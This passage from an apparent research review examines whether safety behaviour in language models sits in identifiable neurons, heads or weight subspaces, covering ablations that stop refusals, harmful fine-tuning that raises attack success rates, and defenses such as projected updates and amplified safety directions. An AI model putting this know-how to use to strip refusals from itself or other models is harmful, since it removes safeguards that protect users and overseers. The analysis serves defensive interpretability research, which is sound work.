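| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MultiJail | 31.5 | 67.5 | 35.1 | 40.7 |

Masking random neurons raised the rate by at most 2.8 points, so masking either selected set had a real effect. Zhang, Xie and colleagues call the two effects comparable and conclude that safety in other languages relies heavily on the neurons shared with English. But masking the shared neurons raised the rate only 16 to 37 percent as much as masking each language's full set. The averages cover slightly different languages. The shared sets are also smaller, so their effect per neuron could still be large. Still, most of the effect seems to depend on masking neurons outside the shared set.

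The study also reports that languages with more safety neurons are safer, which is hard to reconcile with its overlap figures. If the lists for jailbreak and ordinary requests were equally long, English would have the fewest safety neurons, because its two lists overlap the most. The lists must therefore differ in length, so it is hard to tell whether the number of neurons reflects the model's safety or how the method selects them.

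In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, a related team (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same mix of shared and separate neurons in models that read images. They searched for safety neurons using requests in ten languages, some with the harm mainly in the text and others with it mainly in the image. They describe the overlap between the neurons found for different languages, and between those found for the two kinds of risk, as moderate. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the selected neurons raised the attack success rate from 20 to 58 percent when the harm was in the text, and from 31 to 51 percent when it was in the image. Masking random neurons had little effect on the rate for text and slightly lowered it for images.

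Li, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found at most nine image safety neurons in any model, but they kept only neurons that passed a causal test. Shi and colleagues take a fixed percentage of the most active neurons and remove those that are also active on harmless inputs, which will nearly always leave a substantial set to compare.

How much languages share may also depend on which layers and models researchers examine. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from a model's internal vectors. Languages shared the most in the middle layers, but safety signals were strongest in other layers. Refusal worked in much the same way across languages in models that keep safety and language largely separate, but not in models where the two are entangled. In the entangled models, changing the weights that matter for safety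 also interfered with how the model handled the language.

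## Whether safety training changes a separate part of weight space

Li and colleagues compared lists of weights, rows and columns, but such lists could miss a clear location for safety if training changed particular combinations of weights. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues searched for such combinations in five open Llama and Qwen models and found none that served safety alone.

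### Subspaces and projections

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, so each input has two weights. Safety training changes the first input's weights by (3, 4) and the second input's by (6, 8). All four weights change, but both changes are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), so they lie on one line, which is a one-dimensional subspace.

Later fine-tuning might change the first input's weights by (5, 0). The part of this update that lies along the line is its projection onto the line. The dot product of (5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 3, so the projection is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). The rest of the update, (3.2, −2.4), is at right angles to the line. An update's energy is its squared length, so the projection holds 3² / 5² = 36 percent of the energy.

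Real layers have thousands of outputs, and safety training changes them in many directions at once. Ponkshe and colleagues subtract each weight matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the aligned model and apply singular value decomposition to the difference. This ranks the directions by how far the weights moved along them. If the columns of U are the top k directions, an update ΔW splits into two parts:

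ΔW = U Uᵀ ΔW + (I − U Uᵀ) ΔW

The first part lies in the candidate safety subspace and the second lies outside it.

A developer's chat model differs from its base model in everything the developer taught it, not just safety. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned base models on safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of answers labeled for harm. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, this training lowered Llama-2-7B's score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74.

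Two controls measure the effect of an arbitrary subspace of the same size. One uses k randomly chosen directions from the same decomposition instead of the top k. The other uses the top k directions of a matrix of random numbers.

### Keeping only the leading directions

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace.

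Both updates were spread evenly, with the share of energy in the subspace growing in proportion to the number of directions. Random subspaces held just as much. The effect on behavior depended more on which directions were kept. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full harmful update raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. With only the leading quarter of the directions, the score rose to 2.34, compared with 1.91 for a random quarter.

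The table shows how much of each update's effect survived with a quarter of the directions, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Math gain, leading | Math gain, random | Rise in harm, leading | Rise in harm, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
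| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions strengthen whatever is being trained. In their view, any change to the weights along these directions has a large effect on behavior, so the directions reflect learning in general rather than safety.

The two smallest models fit this well. In the three larger ones, the leading directions helped harmful training more clearly than math training, and in Qwen-2.5-7B they didn't help math at all. This difference may be noise, since the math gains are small and one point of accuracy is 14 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's whole gain. Still, these results don't establish that the directions strengthen both kinds of training equally.

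General damage to the model doesn't explain the results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU accuracy stayed at 61 to 62 percent under every projection, and the model refused only 3 to 4 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Filtering a contaminated update

A developer is more likely to face a mixed dataset. In the second experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were harmful and the rest were math problems. If harmful behavior had its own directions in weight space, removing them from the update should make the model safer without greatly reducing its math ability.

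Ponkshe and colleagues report that math accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Compared with removing random directions, removing the leading ones reduced accuracy more and made the model no safer.

The table for this experiment seems to list the share of directions kept, because both scores climb toward those of the fully fine-tuned model as the share grows. Full training raised the math accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20 to 30 percent and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With half the directions kept, accuracy was 25 percent and harmfulness 2.15 for both the leading directions and the random matrix. A random choice among the same directions gave 26 percent and 2.09. Halving the update therefore preserved about half of the math gain and less than a third of the rise in harmfulness. This is a reasonable trade, but a developer could make it without selecting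 particular directions.

### Overlap between updates and between activations

The first two experiments tested only subspaces built from the alignment change. To look for others, the third compares the leading directions of different updates with each other. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the leading directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator adds up the squared dot products between directions in the two sets. If each set has two directions, and the sets share one and the other two are at right angles, the overlap is 1/2. Two random sets of 410 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.10.

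Safety training increases refusal and harmful training reduces it, so if both act on a common safety subspace, their weight updates should overlap more than any other pair. Ponkshe and colleagues plot the overlaps as curves but don't tabulate them. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair in any layer of the five models. The closest pair was typically the math and harmful updates. When the researchers did their own safety training, it was the math and safety updates.

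This evidence is weaker than it seems. The math and harmful updates both came from short training runs that started from the same aligned model, and that alone could make them similar. The measure is also based only on a layer's outputs. Suppose one update changes the first input's weights by (3, 4) and another changes the second input's weights by (3, 4). Their overlap is 1, even though the two updates respond to different inputs. Safety training could therefore affect the same outputs as math training and still be separate, if it acts only when a request is harmful.

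In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared activations by giving the models 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 harmful prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and recording the residual stream at the last generated token. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the math prompts. But ToxiGen consists of statements about groups of people, while BeaverTails consists of questions and requests, so the two differ in much more than harm. The largest directions in the residual stream may also be common to all text, and a refusal direction could be too small to appear among them.

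Ponkshe and colleagues accept Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction can control refusal. They consider this local control, and reject only the idea of a stable subspace specific to safety.

### Defenses that project updates

Several defenses assume that safety training changes a separate subspace of the weights. SafeLoRA projects fine-tuning updates onto the change that alignment made, while SaLoRA keeps updates away from features linked to safety. If the leading directions of this subspace strengthen all behaviors, including harmful ones, filtering updates by them mostly controls how much the model changes and does little to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Such a defense could still work by reducing the overall effect of fine-tuning, so it should have to outperform a random projection of the same size.

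The result doesn't apply equally to all of these defenses. Ponkshe and colleagues multiply the update on the left, which restricts what a layer can output. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies it on the right, which restricts the inputs it responds to:

ΔW → ΔW Π

The matrix Π removes the input patterns that occur on a set of harmful prompts. For such an input x, Πx is zero, so the update leaves the layer's output unchanged. The method works even if math and safety share every output direction. However, its guarantee covers only input patterns like those recorded, and a disguised harmful request may produce different ones.

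Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that projection can fail even if a sensitive subspace does exist. Suppose fine-tuning starts at right angles to it. The direction of training changes as the weights move, because the loss surface is curved, and this can bend the path toward the subspace. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance moved into the subspace grows at least as fast as γt², where t is training time and γ measures the bending. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by the sharpness λ of the subspace:

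loss of safety ≥ constant × λ × (γt²)² = constant × λγ²t⁴

If this bound is tight, doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. The argument shows why checking only the first update is not enough, but it applies to unrestricted training. A defense that projects every update stops the weights from moving in a fixed subspace, and would fail only if the directions that matter for safety changed during training.

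### Why removing directions worked in Llama 2

Wei and colleagues stopped most refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat by removing a small share of its ranks, without reducing its accuracy. The removed ranks look like the separate subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues failed to find, but the two studies chose their directions differently.

Wei and colleagues used ActSVD to rank directions by their contribution to outputs on refusals, then excluded those needed for ordinary instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how far the weights had moved along them and excluded nothing. Their candidate subspace is therefore more like Wei and colleagues' top safety ranks before the exclusion. Removing those ranks also destroyed Llama 2's other abilities. Both studies thus found that the leading directions serve many purposes, but a smaller set that matters mainly for refusal could still exist among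 the remaining directions.

The studies also used different interventions. Wei and colleagues deleted part of the finished weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues filtered later updates, and those updates may bypass the directions that refusal depends on. Researchers could make the studies more comparable by removing the directions needed for ordinary tasks from the alignment change, then repeating the projection experiments with what remains.

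### Evidence for a compact safety subspace

The size of the subspace also matters. The smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested in Llama-2-7B has about 40 directions per matrix, and the next has 1,024. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built their subspace from the same kind of weight difference and needed far fewer directions. They trained Llama-2-7B for safety with DPO, then added only the top six directions of the change to the base model, which lowered its attack success rate (ASR) to zero, matching the trained model. In three other trained models, three directions were enough.

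They then amplified the six directions before fine-tuning the model on other data. With amplification, the ASR was 7 percent instead of 52 after training on Dolly, and 9 percent instead of 63 after training on 100 harmful examples. The benefit was much smaller in some cases. For a Mistral model trained on Alpaca, the ASR fell only from 69 to 66 percent. Amplification also made the Llama model less helpful, and the model answered some harmful requests with just "No".

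A subspace can be compact without being separate. Perin and colleagues chose the number of directions using only attack success rate (ASR), so the same six directions might also carry much of what the model learned about being helpful. That would be consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that safety and helpfulness share many neurons.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found a similar concentration in gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR to 95.5 percent, then brought it back to zero by training on a single refusal. In four models, the top 20 directions of the gradient from one refusal held 86 to 95 percent of its energy. Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because a layer's gradient on one example can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens. The leading directions for one general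 refusal also largely matched those for a whole set of refusals, with overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94. This is more informative than the concentration, but without the same comparison for math examples, it doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for a usable safety subspace. They made an unsafe copy of a chat model by training it on 500 harmful answers, and subtracted its weights from the original's to get a "safety vector". They kept only the part of this vector that lay in the leading output directions on 128 refusals, then added that part to models that fine-tuning had made unsafe.

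After fine-tuning on news classification, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 4 percent of AdvBench requests. Adding the projected vector raised refusals to 100 percent and lowered news classification accuracy only from 86 to 85 percent. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole vector, gave 51 percent refusals and 69 percent accuracy.

In another test, researchers trained the same model to resist jailbreaks. It refused more harmful requests, but its score on following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model, it refused as many AdvBench requests as the trained model and scored 81.9 on following instructions. A developer can evidently get the benefit of safety training while avoiding much of the loss in instruction following.

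Zhou, Qiu and colleagues infer that the subspace is independent of general abilities. Their results don't require this conclusion, because the vector they projected came from safety training. If the leading directions strengthen whatever is being trained, projecting a safety update onto them would preserve its effect and discard less useful changes. Projecting a math update into the same subspace would distinguish the two explanations. If the projected update still improved math, the subspace would not be specific to safety. The main experiments also lack a comparison with a random subspace of the same size.

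### Changing the coordinates or the training

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) accept that safety is entangled with other abilities in a model's original weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates taken from the layer's inputs on harmful requests and refusals. It then freezes the 10 percent of these coordinates with the largest safety gradients.

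After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on math, its attack success rate, measured by keyword and averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, was 20.8 percent with nothing frozen. It was 9.2 percent with important weights frozen in the original coordinates and 6.9 percent with WSR-Tune, which freezes them in new coordinates. Most of the protection therefore came from freezing. The new coordinates lowered the attack success rate by another 2.3 points but also lowered math accuracy by 1.4 points. Freezing 1 percent of the new coordinates worked as well as freezing 10 percent. Safety may be concentrated in very few of them, or training in these coordinates may itself do less damage to safety. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish these explanations.

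Whether safety has separate directions may also depend on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of a safety update with those of the model's existing weights. Their similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their own safety training, the method more likely to produce entanglement.

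## What a loss of refusal after ablation proves

Most claims to have located safety behavior rest on an argument from ablation, which has four steps:

1. Ablating a region R makes the model refuse far fewer harmful requests.
2. Ablating a random region of the same size does not.
3. The model's other abilities survive the loss of R.
4. Therefore, safety is located in R.

A good experiment can establish the three premises, but none of them contains the word "located", and whether the conclusion follows depends on what that word means. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe two extreme meanings. In the weakest sense, a behavior is located wherever an edit can change it, so every successful edit proves a location by definition. In the strictest sense, the location has to be unique, or at least necessary. They point out that monitoring a model's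 truthfulness by watching a few attention heads requires the strict sense. Protecting refusals by freezing R also requires it, because if other parts of the model can control refusal too, it can change while R stays the same.

### What each premise needs

To show that refusals fell, researchers need a reliable count, based on requests that they didn't use to choose R.

Comparison with a random region is useful only if that region had a fair chance of mattering. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows how little the comparison can prove. The study identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that five open models use for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science. For five of the tasks, ablating these parts lowered accuracy clearly more than ablating an equal number of random parts of the same kind. But ablating the parts found for a different task did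 almost the same damage. A task's own parts mattered only 0.7 percentage points more than another task's with one scoring method, and 5.4 points more with a second.

Individual neurons were much more specific. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's. However, only about 4 percent of the neurons selected for a typical example were among those selected for at least half of the examples. A region can therefore be stable because every task needs it, or it can be specific to a task but vary between examples.

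If other abilities survive the ablation, that should rule out a region that every task needs, provided that the utility tests can detect the damage. Researchers could also ablate regions selected for arithmetic or translation and count refusals. Li and Kim ran a similar test on Llama 2 and found that removing units that mainly served utility weakened refusals, but less than removing the safety units did.

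### Chains and parallel parts

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose part A of a model recognizes a harmful request, part B carries this information to the end of the prompt, and part C turns it into the word "Sorry". In this chain, the model refuses only if all three parts work. In a parallel arrangement, A and B each recognize harm, and either can produce a refusal alone. In a mixed arrangement, A and B each recognize harm, but both depend on C to write "Sorry".

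| Removed | Chain | Parallel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| B | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| C | Complies | – | Complies |
| A and B | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Every part of the chain satisfies the premises. Removing any one part stops refusals but leaves the model able to do arithmetic, and removing something unrelated doesn't stop refusals. Researchers using this argument would therefore place safety in A, B or C, depending on which part they happened to test.

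Adding a restoration test doesn't solve this problem. If A stops working, supplying the normal output of either B or C makes the model output "Sorry". B and C are therefore both necessary for refusal and, with the rest of the model in place, each sufficient for it.

The table for the chain also fits a unanimous vote. Suppose A, B and C work in parallel, each adding 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses only at a score of 3. Removing any one of them stops refusals, as in the chain. Researchers could tell the two arrangements apart by removing A and recording the activity of B and C. In a chain, B and C would lose the signal they normally receive, while in a vote they would stay as active as before.

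Kazemi and colleagues reported in 2026 that refusal depends on several single neurons, each of which is necessary. This supports localization in the sense that no other part of the model fully made up for the loss of any of these neurons. But because each one is necessary, none of them can be the only location of refusal. The finding fits better with neurons that act in sequence, or whose combined output must reach a threshold.

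In the parallel arrangement, neither A nor B is necessary, although both carry the function. Testing parts one at a time would miss both, and self-repair can hide important components for the same reason. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) gives an example from a small language model, involving neurons that help a classifier tell AI-written text from human text. For text from five of the six AI systems, replacing these neurons' activations with averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, about as little as for random neurons. In a patching test, however, the neurons were partly necessary, so the result depended on the intervention.

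*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same difference mathematically in a simplified model. Patching changes the contrast between two inputs, while ablation removes a component's whole contribution. When several components carry the same information, the two tests can disagree even without measurement error. In that case, an ablation with no effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

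The mixed arrangement may be the most misleading for safety research, because ablating one part at a time would identify only C, the part that writes "Sorry", and miss both parts that recognize harm.

Components in real models contribute to a behavior by degrees, so whether one is necessary depends on how far the behavior leads the alternatives. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. In five open models, MLPs near the end of the network produced most of these wrong signs. Subtracting a single direction from the residual stream reversed 13 of 14 new errors on one task in Llama-3.3-70B, but it almost never worked in Phi-4.

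In Phi-4, about 15 layers contributed redundantly to the sign, and its typical lead over the opposite sign was 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to one. An intervention could remove half of that lead without changing the output. A count of refusals can also miss such an effect, because it changes only when removing a part changes the model's answer.

### Editing facts in layers that don't hold them

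Researchers often check a proposed location by changing the model there and seeing whether its behavior changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this check is valid for facts. The study used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could state correctly.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts. The method adds random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete it correctly. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The original activations of a few neighboring MLP layers are then copied into the noisy run. If this raised the probability to 0.5, those layers would have restored (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 54 percent of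 the loss.

They also edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If the traced layers store the fact, editing those layers should work best. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

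These figures somewhat exaggerate the mismatch. ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the greatest possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, where success varied more. Across all combinations of method and goal, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation, and it helped little even for erasing a fact, the goal closest to ablation. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them led to the same conclusion.

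Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. If so, an edit to a layer that doesn't store the fact can override what the storing layers contribute, and a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stores the fact. The study covers only short factual prompts and two models, and refusal may work differently.

A defender of ablation can also reply that removing a component should matter only if it was contributing something, whereas an edit adds new information and can override a fact that the edited layer never stored. This is a good reply for ablations that set a component's output to zero. It works less well for flattening a head's attention, which can add a signal that the head doesn't normally produce.

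Later studies have offered explanations for the mismatch and found limits to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can change an answer by activating a dormant pathway, one that doesn't normally affect the output. They connect this to the kind of edit ROME makes, which would explain how an edit can work where the model doesn't normally look up the fact.

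In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem lies in how researchers locate facts. Causal tracing measures only effects on the final output, so it may select parts that format an answer after other parts have retrieved it. The team instead looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact, such as the layers where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the model's activations. They edited equally large parts of three models and tested whether the edits lasted.

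The researchers tested the edits by rephrasing the questions as multiple choice, and by retraining the model on half of the original facts and checking whether the other half came back. Edits to the retrieval layers held up better in both tests, while edits placed by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model. Location may therefore matter more for whether a change lasts than for whether it works at first.

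In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with information whose location they knew. They trained models on personal details of invented people, allowing each group of details to change only its own 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then applied existing methods for making a model forget, and measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change distinguished the weights that held the details from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

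For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method that the researchers had given the location in advance scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well. But after further training on other people's details, more of the addresses resurfaced with the existing method than with the other. For numeric details, the two methods resisted this attack equally well.

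So a model can stop producing information even when the edit mostly misses the weights that store it. Researchers could build a similar test for refusal. Qi, Wu and colleagues trained base models to refuse by changing only 1 percent of their weights, so they know which weights changed. Running SNIP or Wanda on such a model would show whether these methods identify those weights. The base models already had some tendency to refuse, so the test would cover only the refusal behavior that the new training added.

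### Objections and replies for refusal

A model can stop refusing and still recognize harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) asked chat models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the models' activations along a direction associated with harm changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes models refuse. Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

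That study didn't ablate neurons or heads, so it shows that recognition and refusal can be separated, but not that a particular ablation separates them. Researchers could test this by asking the ablated model whether the requests it now answers are harmful. It is reasonable to focus on locating refusal, since recognizing harm protects nobody if the model answers anyway, but the conclusion then changes from "safety is located in R" to "refusal is located in R". It also leaves open whether R computes the decision to refuse or only produces the text of the refusal.

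Ablation can also push activations outside their normal range. Replacing activations with averages, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did, is less disruptive than setting them to zero. Li and Subramani repeated their own experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

Another reply is to compare against random controls, but the result can depend on the intervention. Wang and Veitch found this when they tried to make Alpaca-7B, an older open model, more truthful. They chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. With a standard edit that shifts each head's output by a fixed amount along one direction, these heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets.

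Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training across all the heads. They also trained edits for 24 single heads picked at random, and five of these worked just as well, although none of the five had stood out in the original selection. The standard edit had given the chosen heads an advantage partly because the researchers computed it from the same activations they used to select those heads.

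A trained edit can change a model in far more ways than an ablation can, so this result doesn't show that removing random heads would stop refusals. But choosing what to ablate can also involve a large search. Wei and colleagues tried many cutoffs, and Yu and colleagues trained the switches that selected their circuit. A stricter control would repeat the search with R excluded. If it found another region whose removal stopped refusals, R would not be the only place where refusal can fail.

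Different ablation methods also select different parts of a model, as Zhou and colleagues' two methods did with attention heads. Both selections could be right, because each method might disrupt a different step of the same process, but then R would not be the only location of safety.

Transfer to new prompts is better evidence that a region doesn't just reflect the data used to find it. In several studies, regions found with one set of harmful requests also affected refusals on another. However, a region involved in all refusals should transfer best, and it might only produce a refusal's opening words. Transfer also doesn't guarantee that a search with a second dataset would find the same region, a criterion that Li and colleagues found was not met.

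If fine-tuning removes refusals while the parts identified by ablation are frozen, refusal in the original model may still have depended on those parts. The ablation result would then still be correct, but a developer couldn't rely on freezing those parts to protect refusals.

Restoration tests, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, are the best evidence that an ablation's effect isn't just damage. But if refusal depends on a chain of components, restoring a late one brings refusal back even if an earlier one determines whether the model refuses. Copied activations might also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, such as the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

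### A bottleneck under stated conditions

The three premises support the weaker conclusion that R is a bottleneck for a measured behavior, under a given intervention, on given prompts. A bottleneck is a part that the behavior requires under those conditions. R may be one of several bottlenecks, and it need not contain whatever detects that a request is harmful.

The behavior has to be part of the claim because the same region can be a bottleneck for one measure but not another. The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B were a bottleneck for the standard refusal wording, but most of the new answers still declined the request.

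Zhou and colleagues' results depended on the combination of intervention and prompts. They shrank the outputs of up to five attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested the model on JailbreakBench. When they used the same heads for every request, the attack success rate didn't rise. When they chose four heads separately for each request, it rose by 45 percentage points. Under this intervention, they found bottlenecks for individual requests but none shared by the whole collection, though they did find a shared one when they flattened attention instead.

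Whether a region counts as a bottleneck also depends on how large a drop in refusals counts as a failure. *ApproxBrain* (2026) studied artificial networks based on maps of real neural connections and searched for small groups of neurons that could perform a task. Changing the task changed which neurons the network required, and some alternative groups passed only when the researchers accepted a less exact match. Similarly, a region might be a bottleneck if refusals must stay above 90 percent, but not if the threshold is 50 percent.

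In the main result for Llama-2-7B-Chat, zeroing a selected set of under 3 percent of the weights stopped most refusals of AdvBench requests, as counted by keyword, with some loss of accuracy. This is enough to warn a developer that a small change can disable the model's refusals. To justify freezing or monitoring only those weights, the developer would also need evidence that refusals can't fail another way while those weights stay the same.
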